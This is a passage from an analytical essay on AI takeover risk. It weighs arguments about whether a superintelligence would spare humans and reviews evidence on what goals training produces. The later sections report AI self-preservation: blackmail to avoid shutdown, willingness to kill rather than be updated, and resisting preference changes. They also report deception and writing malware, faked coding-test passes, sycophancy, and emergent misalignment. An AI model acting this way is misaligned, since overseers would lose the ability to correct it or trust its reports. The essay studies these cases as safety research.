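Limiting how hard the AI pushes towards the top of its scale protects people, but limiting its scores doesn't have the same effect. In the railway example and the thin-spike model, no score can be higher than 1, yet the AI still pursues the highest score available.

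Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute that its goal doesn't mention unchanged, so that any progress on its goal is a real gain for people. This is difficult because the designers left those attributes out when they couldn't list or measure them. The second is for people to keep updating the goal as the world changes, so that it always includes what matters most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. If people combine both remedies and choose the right attributes at each step, the process reaches the best possible state.

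Neth doubts that people could carry this out, because they would have to measure the very things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. People could follow it without measuring every attribute, but they would have to notice the decline, which might be delayed or have some other cause. They would also need an AI that lets them switch it off or change its goal. Once an AI has taken over, its builders can no longer do either, so the models with a fixed goal apply.

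## The cost of leaving people alive

After a takeover, people could no longer protect themselves, and their lives would depend on what the AI did with the things they need. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives three reasons why even a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone. He is responding to people who think it would leave us alone because our needs are tiny compared with what a superintelligence could get from the rest of the solar system.

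An AI that left people and other living things alive would give up the energy it could get by burning them. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't redone in years, that burning the life on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. If that held everywhere, burning all life on Earth would yield as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much in less than half a millisecond, so an AI that had already captured the Sun's output would gain almost nothing. The fuel would be more useful at the start, when the AI had few other sources of energy. Soares argues that a faster start could let its probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

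He also expects us to lose the sunlight. Most of the Sun's light goes into empty space, and a Dyson sphere is a proposed shell or swarm of solar collectors that would catch it. An AI that built one would leave the Earth to freeze, even if it never harmed anyone directly, unless it left a gap for sunlight to reach us. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) describe two difficulties with this in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of their book's online supplement. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so the gap wouldn't stay lined up with us on its own. The collectors would also give off infrared heat, which would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. They think an AI could probably leave a gap, but only if it made an effort.

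Finally, people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everybody than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this. A commenter on his post replies that guarding people would also take few resources, since several superintelligent police officers per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. That seems right, but an indifferent AI would still choose whichever option used fewer resources, and killing people once might well use fewer than guarding them forever.

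### What $77 has to do with it

Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky compares this to the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion, which is $77.

People could survive on far less. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. On Arnault's scale, that is less than a twentieth of a cent. The real requirement would be larger, because people get their energy from food and plants store only a small fraction of the light they receive, but still very small.

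Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford to. Even if he spent his money on random $77 purchases, it would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible purchases than that. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a pile of 41 stones. You could easily keep such a pile in your house, but you almost certainly don't.

Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to". He is arguing against the claim, popular among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that superintelligences will leave us alone because the solar system is large. He answers that its size makes little difference. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive with a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but an AI without that goal would have no reason to give up even that much.

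This assumes that the AI has a use for all the sunlight. A superintelligence might take a few gigawatts and stop, as plenty of people stop working once they have enough money. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another one. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and he thinks training for this produces AIs that keep looking for ways to do better. He adds that an AI left with a hundred separate wants by its training would have a reason to enclose the Sun if a little more energy could always help satisfy even one of them.

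That argument seems good to me, but it also helps the other side. The more wants an AI has, the more likely it is that one of them is about people. It is still more likely to have a use for more energy than for our survival, because energy would serve far more kinds of wants. But someone who expects an AI to have a messy collection of goals can't also assume that none of them will be about people.

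### The price as a delay

The $77 comparison applies to an AI that already controls the rest of the Sun's output. At first, though, the AI and most of the resources it could easily reach would be on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes. If it spared people, it would probably lose mainly time, because it would have to work around them.

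In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI, estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

Such a delay would reduce the number of galaxies a probe could reach. The farthest galaxies still within reach are roughly 16 billion light years away, and that limit moves about one light year closer each year, so the reachable volume shrinks by about three parts in 16 billion a year. If that volume now contains 20 billion galaxies, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, a year's delay loses about four of them and a month's delay about a third of one.

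With a month's delay, the AI would therefore lose around 16 trillionths of everything it could ever have. But that is a third of a galaxy, or some 30 billion stars, about four for every person alive. Whether an AI that cared about people would accept this loss could depend on whether it measured the loss as a share of the total or as a number of stars.

### Cows, horses and hot dogs

Perhaps people could be useful enough to an AI to make up for the resources they use. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage. In the nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

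Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. So it makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and swaps 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five. If we are Sylvania and the AI is Freedonia, it might seem that the AI should always prefer to trade with us.

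However, Ricardo's result compares trading with leaving each other alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that one side could do better still by killing the other and taking its possessions. Suppose Sylvania's land would save Freedonia ten hours of work and conquering it would take three. Conquest then saves a net seven hours, while trade saved one. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* similarly objects that nobody has to pay people they can rob or force to work.

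Even without violence, people might be unable to support themselves. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but if a horse's work is worth $5 a day and its hay and stable cost $8, its owner loses money by keeping it. Comparative advantage means there will always be something that people could most usefully do, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that it doesn't mean they will earn enough to live on. To earn that much, people would have to use the resources that keep them alive to make something the AI valued more than what it could make from those resources itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

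Soares also discusses cows because people sometimes take comfort in our not having killed them all. He thinks we keep them largely because we don't yet know how to rearrange their atoms into anything more useful to us. If lab-grown meat became good enough, there might be far fewer cows. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI could take a person apart and build a better trading partner from the pieces. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like horses, which supports Soares's view that being liked matters more than being useful.

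The economic case for optimism is stronger while people still own property. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so people can specialise and trade with AIs, and that the humans who own AIs will spend some of their gains on things other humans produce. It concedes that good wages are plausible but not guaranteed. The argument relies on property rights, and after a takeover people would own only what the AI let them keep.

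The history of colonisation gives some support to both sides. Yudkowsky observes that Europeans could become richer by taking Native Americans' land than by leaving it to them and trading. *Comparative advantage and AI* calls the related claim that there was little trade "wildly mistaken". Trade was extensive and in many places lasted for generations, but it did not stop the colonists from taking most of the land once they had the power to do so.

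### Could people negotiate?

People might be able to offer peace even if they had nothing to sell. Wars destroy things that both sides want, so there is usually some agreement both would prefer to fighting. Matthew Barnett, who compared humanity to one selfish person among billions, expects AIs with different goals from ours to recognize this and make such an agreement.

Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of all resources. If the winner gets everything that is left, the AI can expect 85.5% of the original resources and people can expect 4.5%. Any agreement that gives people between 4.5% and 14.5% is better for both than war. An AI might accept such an agreement even if it had no concern for people.

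As the AI gets stronger, this range shrinks. If it's certain to win and fighting would use up only a trillionth of what it will eventually have, it has no reason to offer people more than a trillionth. That might still be plenty to live on, since a trillionth of 20 billion galaxies is about two billion stars. But people would need the AI to keep honouring the agreement after they could no longer threaten it. An AI might solve this by visibly changing its own goals while it was still weak, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest. Otherwise, the settlement lasts only as long as people can impose serious losses on the AI for breaking it.

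A deal could also be a bad one. *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that if one side has no leverage, the other might offer it only a painless death in return for not resisting.

So neither trade nor negotiation gives an all-powerful, wholly indifferent AI much reason to spare anyone. I think Soares is right about such an AI, except possibly one that expects someone else to reward it for sparing people. The more important disagreement is about whether the AI would be wholly indifferent.

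### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered Soares in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people. But he thinks Soares has the wrong explanation, because Soares never asks how much the AI would gain.

Christiano guesses that killing everyone would get an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thinks the most important part of this gain would come from not having to keep the Earth habitable while industry grows as fast as possible. He expects that keeping it habitable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He finds it more plausible that people would be killed by pollution and heat from this growth than by a Dyson sphere. The energy in living things is negligible by comparison. Fighting people may be a serious problem for a weak AI, but he thinks even a moderately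 advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from us using less than a trillionth of its resources.

If the gain in atoms and sunlight is that small, almost any preference about whether people live or die, however slight, would outweigh it. Christiano therefore thinks the main question is whether an AI would have such preferences, and complains that Soares hardly discusses it.

Christiano thinks an AI would quite likely care slightly about people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and we spend far more than that on protecting the environment, avoiding the deaths of people we mostly don't care about, and respecting gods we are fairly sure don't exist. An AI would have met the civilisation that created it, and might easily come to care a little about that civilisation, one way or the other. Christiano expects most minds to have messy preferences, and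 says he knows of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

He nevertheless lists three ways a takeover could kill people, each of which he considers more likely than death by indifference:

- **War between AIs.** Several powerful AIs might have to grow quickly or seize people's resources in order to beat one another. Christiano considers this the likeliest cause.
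- **A weak AI taking over.** It might carry out threats to make people back down, or be unable to make sure they were harmless without killing them.
- **Other preferences.** An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, might be too impatient to wait, or might just dislike people.

Saving people would set an AI back much more during a war than if it had no rival. Suppose two warring AIs are each doubling their factories every ten days, and one pauses for three days to move people to safety. It will then have about 19% less industry than its rival, which could decide the war. Without a rival, the same pause would lose it only a trillionth or two of its long-run resources. So an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to save us might still let us die if it were in a race.

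The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to slow down. But as another commenter points out, they might also agree to divide everything among themselves and leave us out, so peace between AIs would not guarantee our safety.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he's right, the cause of death that worries Christiano most becomes less likely. Sparing people would also take very few of the AI's resources, so Soares's argument that everyone would die would depend even more on the AI not caring about them.

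### Shares and stars

Suppose an AI does care slightly. Whether this is enough to save anyone depends on what "slightly" means.

In one formula from the models of incomplete goals, value was a sum of square roots. If an AI with that kind of goal gave people's welfare a millionth of the weight it gave paperclips, it would spend about a trillionth of its resources on people. If it instead added up the amounts themselves, so that a unit spent on people always counted for a millionth of a unit spent on paperclips, it would spend nothing on people.

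The decision about people already alive is slightly different, because the AI makes it once and gives up a roughly fixed amount by sparing them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI for which killing one person is as bad as losing a thousandth of a star. Sparing eight billion people would be worth eight million stars to this AI, which the commenter thinks is enough. But if sparing them takes a month, and the AI loses 30 billion stars by waiting that long, it will kill everybody. This AI would give up a thousand stars to save a city of a million people, but it would have to care about each person nearly 4,000 times as much to accept the month's delay.

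Greenblatt's and Christiano's arguments work for an AI that would give up some small share of whatever it has. People often behave like this. Someone who would not kill a stranger for a million dollars usually doesn't reconsider when the offer rises to a billion, and may think it wrong to put a price on a life at all. An AI that learned this sort of restraint would spare us no matter how many stars it could reach, but one that only adds up the value of outcomes might not. I'm not sure which is more natural for a superintelligence, and much of the disagreement about slight caring seems to depend on that question.

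Even caring of the right kind can fail. Greenblatt describes three cases:

- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay costs it much more than a millionth of what it wants. (He notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over, and would be more willing to make deals with people.)
- It is in a race with other AIs, and they can't coordinate.
- It never gets round to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out very cheap, very minor wishes that have nothing to do with their main work, and a superintelligence might have the same failing.

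He puts the chance that slight caring exists and is enough at around 70%.

Slight concern for people also offers them little protection during the takeover itself. If killing a billion people raised an AI's chance of success from 99% to 99.1%, its expected gain would be a thousandth of everything it hoped to have. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of that total to spare them would gain a million times as much by killing them.

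The resources an AI would need to keep people alive depend on how much else it preserves. Greenblatt thinks it could probably keep the Earth's environment intact for less than a billionth of its resources. It could use even less by boiling the oceans and keeping people in shelters. It might need only about a trillionth if it scanned everyone's brain and ran the scans on a computer, though many people would regard that as death.

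### Is slight caring almost as hard as alignment?

Soares ended his original post by saying that making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". This sounds odd, because a little of something is usually easier to get than a lot.

His view makes more sense if we separate how much an AI cares from what it cares about. Getting an AI to care about the right thing is no easier when it only needs to care a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that has all of our values but gives them little weight from one that has some of our values, or distorted versions of them. Only the first would set aside a small part of the universe and use it as we would want. They expect training to produce something more like the second, if it produces any caring at all.

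Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and would spend a billionth of the universe on it. The AI would still have to decide what the phrase meant. It could grant every wish without safeguards, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It could also count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

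An AI's other preferences might also interfere. An AI that liked having humans around might still want to edit them, just as people who love nature might, with enough power, get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects it to replace us with an optimised imitation, which he counts as killing us.

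This concession brings him closer to Christiano than his original post suggests. Both take seriously the possibility that an AI might have some preference involving people, but they disagree about how often such a preference would let actual people go on living.

The answer probably depends on whether the AI wants to have humans or wants to avoid harming the ones who exist. An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to having as much humanity as possible would find present-day people an inefficient way to do it. Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI shaped by human culture might respect the boundaries of beings that are already there. Such an AI would have no wish to create humans, and would treat octopus people the same way if it had found them instead. It could leave people alone or ask them what they want, so it wouldn't need to solve many of the puzzles about what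 they would want after long reflection.

That makes the target look wider than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. "Don't kill people who object to being killed" leaves much less room for interpretation than "give people a wonderful future", and the nematode paradise violates it. But the AI couldn't leave us entirely alone. It would be using the Sun and the surrounding planets, so it would have to deliberately provide for us in some ways, such as supplying light and removing heat. It would also want to stop us from building another superintelligence. Its respect for boundaries would have to survive these exceptions and any changes it made to its own mind.

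Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for doubt, based on how preferences form. They accept that humans can come to care about almost anything they encounter, but they guess that this is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past, which an AI wouldn't share. Christiano, by contrast, takes human behaviour as some evidence about minds in general. Humans are a single example, so they are weak evidence for either view, and evidence about how training affects AIs would be more useful.

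### Payment from outside

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else made it worthwhile. In the simplest version, an AI that expected to meet alien civilisations one day could scan human brains, store the scans and offer them to any aliens who wanted us back. Soares considers this plausible. The AI might also behave well towards us in case powerful strangers later judged it by its record.

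The stranger versions involve acausal trade, an exchange between parties who can't communicate, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will reciprocate. Some people imagine such a trade between worlds where humanity succeeds in aligning AI and worlds where it fails.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi turns this idea into a plan. If we build superintelligence safely, our descendants will have enormous resources. He proposes that they use a few of these to run many simulations, detailed enough to fool a young AI, of societies like ours that are about to build a superintelligence. Whenever an AI takes over in a simulation, they would reward it with ten real planets if it changed its own code so that it would never harm the humans on its Earth, and did so before it became clever enough to test whether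 its world was real.

Suppose we fail, and an AI takes over the real world. It can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If by sparing the Earth it would lose one planet in reality but gain ten in a simulation, it should spare us as long as the chance that it's in such a simulation is above one in eleven. By the time it works out that its world is real, it will already have changed its own code. Matolcsi doesn't consider this a threat, since the AI loses nothing it would otherwise have had.

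An offer of ten planets looks too small to me. If sparing people would mainly delay a paperclip maximiser by a month, in the real world it would lose billions of stars, and ten planets wouldn't make up for that. But our successful descendants could offer far more, so my objection is only to the size of the offer.

Matolcsi quotes three objections from Soares. The first is that our success or failure may already be almost settled. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, its probability is about one in 40 billion trillion, and the survivors could hardly buy a single star for everyone else even if they spent all they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe our chances are anywhere near that bad. He also argues that the calculation could start from the world of 200 years ago, when much more was undecided.

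Soares's second objection is that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer, because different AIs might want paperclips, gold obelisks or something else. Matolcsi answers that in his plan the simulated AI receives planets and can make whatever it likes with them. Soares also doubts that the survivors would want to make the trade, since they might get more joy from one large universe than from two small ones. Matolcsi replies that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save an Earth like ours, and promises to contribute himself if he lives to see that future.

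Some of these arguments depend on unsettled questions about how a rational agent should act when its choices are connected with those of others it can never meet. Christiano mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should cooperate with distant strangers because its own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. He thinks this idea is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about whatever matters a lot to other evolved civilisations. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely.

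Soares and Christiano would probably weigh these possibilities differently even if they agreed on the probabilities. Soares cares mostly about the fate of the whole universe, and writes that whether we end up in an alien zoo or oblivion "doesn't much matter" by comparison. Christiano also cares a great deal about the long-run future, and neither thinks it would be saved by an AI that cared only slightly about people.

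Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if those people are likely to survive, it's misleading to tell them they will almost certainly die, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anybody, saying that he does expect everyone to die in the ordinary sense of the word, and that people have always warned each other about deadly dangers without mentioning a possible afterlife. He also guessed that most people, if they thought about it long enough, would find they cared about more than pleasant lives for themselves and the people they love.

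## Evidence from evolution and from today's AI systems about the goals that training produces

An AI that cared about people even slightly, and in the right way, might spare them, so much depends on what AIs come to want during training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a tangle of alien drives that produce helpful behavior under ordinary conditions and entirely different behavior under others. They argue by analogy with human evolution and cite examples of chatbot behavior as support. Critics reject the analogy and think the examples support the opposite conclusion.

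### Ice cream, sucralose and contraception

Natural selection favours genes that make more copies of themselves, but humans evolved appetites rather than a wish to copy their genes. Those appetites led to surviving children in the places where their ancestors lived, because sweet and fatty food was scarce and full of energy, and sex usually led to babies.

Then people became clever enough to change their surroundings. They made ice cream, which is richer than almost anything their ancestors ate, and later sucralose, which satisfies the taste for sugar while supplying practically no energy. They also developed contraception, which lets people have sex without having babies. Someone who knew only what evolution selects for would have had trouble predicting any of this, especially that an animal shaped to seek energy would pay for food that contains almost none.

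In the analogy, training corresponds to evolution and a high score to surviving children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to acquire the drives that accompanied high scores and then, once it has the power, to seek its own version of sucralose. For example, an AI with a drive for approving replies might produce vast amounts of easily generated approval from machines instead of seeking it from people.

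This picture is more pessimistic than the thought experiments in which only one human value is missing. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current technology is too poor to produce an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty and leaves out only music. He expects training to get some of the goals roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects the most extreme version of those goals to look nothing like what the developers hoped for.

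The analogy with evolution gives good support to the claim that AIs won't want exactly what developers reward, but weaker support to the claim that they will give people no weight at all. People don't care much about genetic fitness, but they care intensely about their children, who were the main route to it. With eight billion people alive, humanity has so far done very well by the measure of genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it is too early to judge, since birth rates fell sharply once people had contraception. Still, people with far better technology would probably keep something like children even if they gave up genes.

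### A genome and a network

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. (The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world.) Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number in the network would affect the score, then adjusts all the numbers together. Evolution can adjust only the genome. A human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't set each connection individually. They build a brain that then learns for itself, and what it learns never gets back into the genes.

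Barnett and colleagues therefore compare evolution to training a learning algorithm that goes on to train a network. It's no surprise if the final network has quirks that nobody could predict from the original goal. Training a network directly is more like a person learning. In their example, someone who grows up in a culture where everybody regards lending money at interest as immoral will very probably come to think so too.

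This does weaken the analogy, but being able to adjust every connection doesn't by itself let developers choose a motive. Gradient descent responds only to scores on the training examples. If two motives would lead to the same answers on every example, the scores can't favour the one the developers intended. Suppose that in 10,000 training conversations, helping the user and pleasing the user call for the same reply 9,900 times. Only the other 100 conversations can distinguish the two motives, and if the scorers prefer the pleasing replies, those 100 will push the network towards pleasing the user. The example about lending has a similar weakness. Children are born with brains that readily absorb the norms of the people around them, and the two sides disagree about whether neural networks do anything comparable.

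Carlsmith's objection to the analogy seems stronger. Evolution couldn't have made humans desire genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model learns what people mean by "helpful" and "honest" from human writing, before developers do much to shape its conduct. It might not be motivated by those concepts, but training is more likely to produce a motive built on a concept that the network already has. Developers can also search for bad motives and train against them, which evolution never did.

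### Six observations, two readings

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) accept that modern AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. They say that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both behave this way, so only unusual cases can distinguish the two. They list six such cases and think these look just like what their theory of alien drives predicts.

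Barnett and colleagues reply that all six examples are bad but human. They name a human counterpart only for Grok, pointing out that Hitler was a real person and wildly antisemitic. The other counterparts in this table are easy enough to supply.

| What the AI did | A human counterpart |
|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware | An employee who schemes to avoid dismissal |
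| In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person rather than undergo an update | Someone who kills to stay alive |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked passing its coding tests, apologised, and then cheated again where it was harder to spot | A student who cheats |
| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | An antisemite |
| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update | A courtier |
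| Chatbots encouraged users' delusions, sometimes with terrible results | A friend who agrees with everything, or a cult leader |

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Clara Collier (2025) makes the same point. Flattery keeps users talking, which is profitable, so it is easy to see why a company's chatbot would flatter them. She also mentions Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Jealousy is a familiar human emotion, and such hostility has since become extremely rare.

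But the table compares behavior, not the motives in dispute. A student cheats to get a grade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have had a similar motive, or it might have had a drive towards a certain pattern of test results that happens to look like cheating from outside.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give stranger examples, which Barnett and colleagues mostly don't address. Conversations between several language models can turn into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote prose that human readers found terrible but other models rated highly, which may be the closest thing so far to an AI version of sucralose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to "protect" them. These seem to be better evidence for alien drives than the other six examples, although a strange habit in a game is far from being a lasting goal.

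Barnett and colleagues discuss jailbreaks, which are inputs that people craft to make an AI ignore its rules. They see no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate among inputs selected to confuse it. That is fair for inputs from other people. But an AI also selects inputs itself when it searches hard for the outcome it rates highest. In the thin-spike model, that search led the AI to the one state where its scores were badly wrong.

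Human-like drives wouldn't necessarily make an AI safe. A reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* commented that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's and would probably be selfish. The two theories still suggest different dangers. An AI with human-like drives is more likely to care a little about people, but also more likely to hate some of them, as the hostility of "MechaHitler" illustrates.

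### Can the theory fail a test?

Both theories allow for AIs that usually behave well and sometimes behave badly, so more examples of either kind won't help much in deciding between them. A better test is why an AI misbehaves. Carlsmith finds that when AIs have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere or resisted being switched off, they have mostly done so for reasons a person can follow, such as finishing a task, being helpful or playing a character, or perhaps from a drive to survive. He has seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of something strange that no human would want. Several such cases, in different settings and not prompted by the instructions, would be strong evidence for alien drives. Carlsmith adds that the evidence could change fast, and that some models' written reasoning already gives him a creepy sense of an alien mind.

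One could also look directly for an AI's equivalent of sucralose, meaning whatever would best satisfy the goals it learned in training. Carlsmith asks how to find the most cat-like picture possible by an image model's standards. Asking the model for one produces a reasonable cat, but the input that the network rates most highly as a cat might be quite different. He leans towards searching for that input, since humans don't necessarily know what tastes best to them either. If AIs have human-like drives, a similar search over an AI's goals should turn up things that people recognise.

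Barnett and colleagues doubt that any result would change Yudkowsky's and Soares's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI's friendliness is very little evidence about what it wants, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues think one could dismiss anybody's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without a specific reason.

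The cookie example leaves out that billions of people have shared food with colleagues and almost none of them were poisoners. We have no such record for superintelligences. Developers also spend months adjusting an AI until it behaves well, which nobody did to the coworker. Even so, if bad behaviour counts as evidence for a theory, good behaviour should count against it. Suppose the alien-drives theory gives a new model a 60% chance of failing some test, and the rival theory gives it 20%. A failure should triple the odds in favour of alien drives. A pass should halve them, because the chances of passing are 40% and 80%. Someone who triples the odds after every failure but doesn't lower them after a pass will end up almost certain of alien drives, as long as models keep failing occasionally.

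Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI often reason in this lopsided way. Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She notes that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AIs would end up with alien values, when he expected programmers to write them by hand. If he reached the same conclusion before anyone had trained an AI like today's, facts about today's training can't be much of the reason for it.

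None of this shows that the theory is false. Another reader objected that some dangers would appear only in very capable AIs, and that an argument can be good before anybody can test it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that strange, high-pressure situations will reveal the difference between what developers want and what they have. Barnett and colleagues expect companies to keep finding problems and fixing them in later versions, as they believe OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Researchers have now tested many models under pressure, and the results are relevant to both predictions.

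### What models choose when someone asks

The most direct way to find out whether an AI cares about people is to offer it choices. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the descriptions in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as having no preference.

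They then tested whether the answers were consistent with each other. If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a piano, it should prefer a parrot to a piano. Random answers would violate this a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time, and bigger models were generally more consistent. More than 60% of the time, the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, with the option that their other answers ranked highest.

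GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, valued human lives, but very unequally. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form U = a ln N + b, where U is the utility the model assigned to N lives, and a and b vary by country. By comparing the curves, they found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny these rankings when asked about them directly.

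The logarithm in that formula is as odd as the exchange rates. Taken literally, it means that saving eight billion people instead of 800 million adds only as much value as saving ten people instead of one. A powerful AI with those preferences would be the kind of near miss that values everything people care about but in the wrong proportions, rather than an AI indifferent to human welfare.

Reassuringly, bigger models were also more strongly opposed to an AI gaining power by force, although some capable models were exceptions. But bigger models were less willing to have their preferences changed later, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. These are all answers to hypothetical questions, and an AI's answers may not match what it does.

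### A narrow lesson with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) shows that a small amount of training can change how an AI responds to unrelated questions. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model a selected set of unrelated questions. In about 20% of its answers, it gave dangerous advice or made claims such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did this.

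In one comparison, the insecure code stayed the same but the user requested it for a security class. Training on those examples didn't have the same broad effect. So the effect seems to have depended on what supplying the code implied about the assistant's intentions, since the code alone was not enough to produce it.

This gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support, because nobody who trained a model to write bad code would have expected it to recommend enslaving humanity. But the model behaved like a familiar sort of villain. The network seems to have stored many kinds of bad conduct close together, so that training it in one kind brought out others. That is a problem for the mathematical models in which an AI's mistakes about different outcomes are independent. If kinds of good conduct are linked in the same way, developers might get a lot of good conduct from limited training, but they might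 also lose a lot of it at once. The model was also hostile to people, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether training produces indifference.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models from several developers under much more pressure. In its best-known scenario, an AI manages email for an invented company, Summit Bridge, and learns from the messages that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed people in such tests to avoid being shut down. A shorter Anthropic post on the same follow-up work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, gives a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. The willingness to kill in the list of six comes from an even more extreme scenario in the 2025 study.

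The researchers built these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and at the time Anthropic knew of no real case like them. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). So the 96% figure shows that an AI trained extensively to be helpful could still put its own survival ahead of a person's interests when the two clashed, but not how often an AI would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

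Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic later concluded the models had learned the behaviour mainly from internet writing that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. After trying several remedies, Anthropic settled on training examples quite unlike the test. In these examples, the user, rather than the AI, has an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has gone through the blackmail test without blackmailing anyone.

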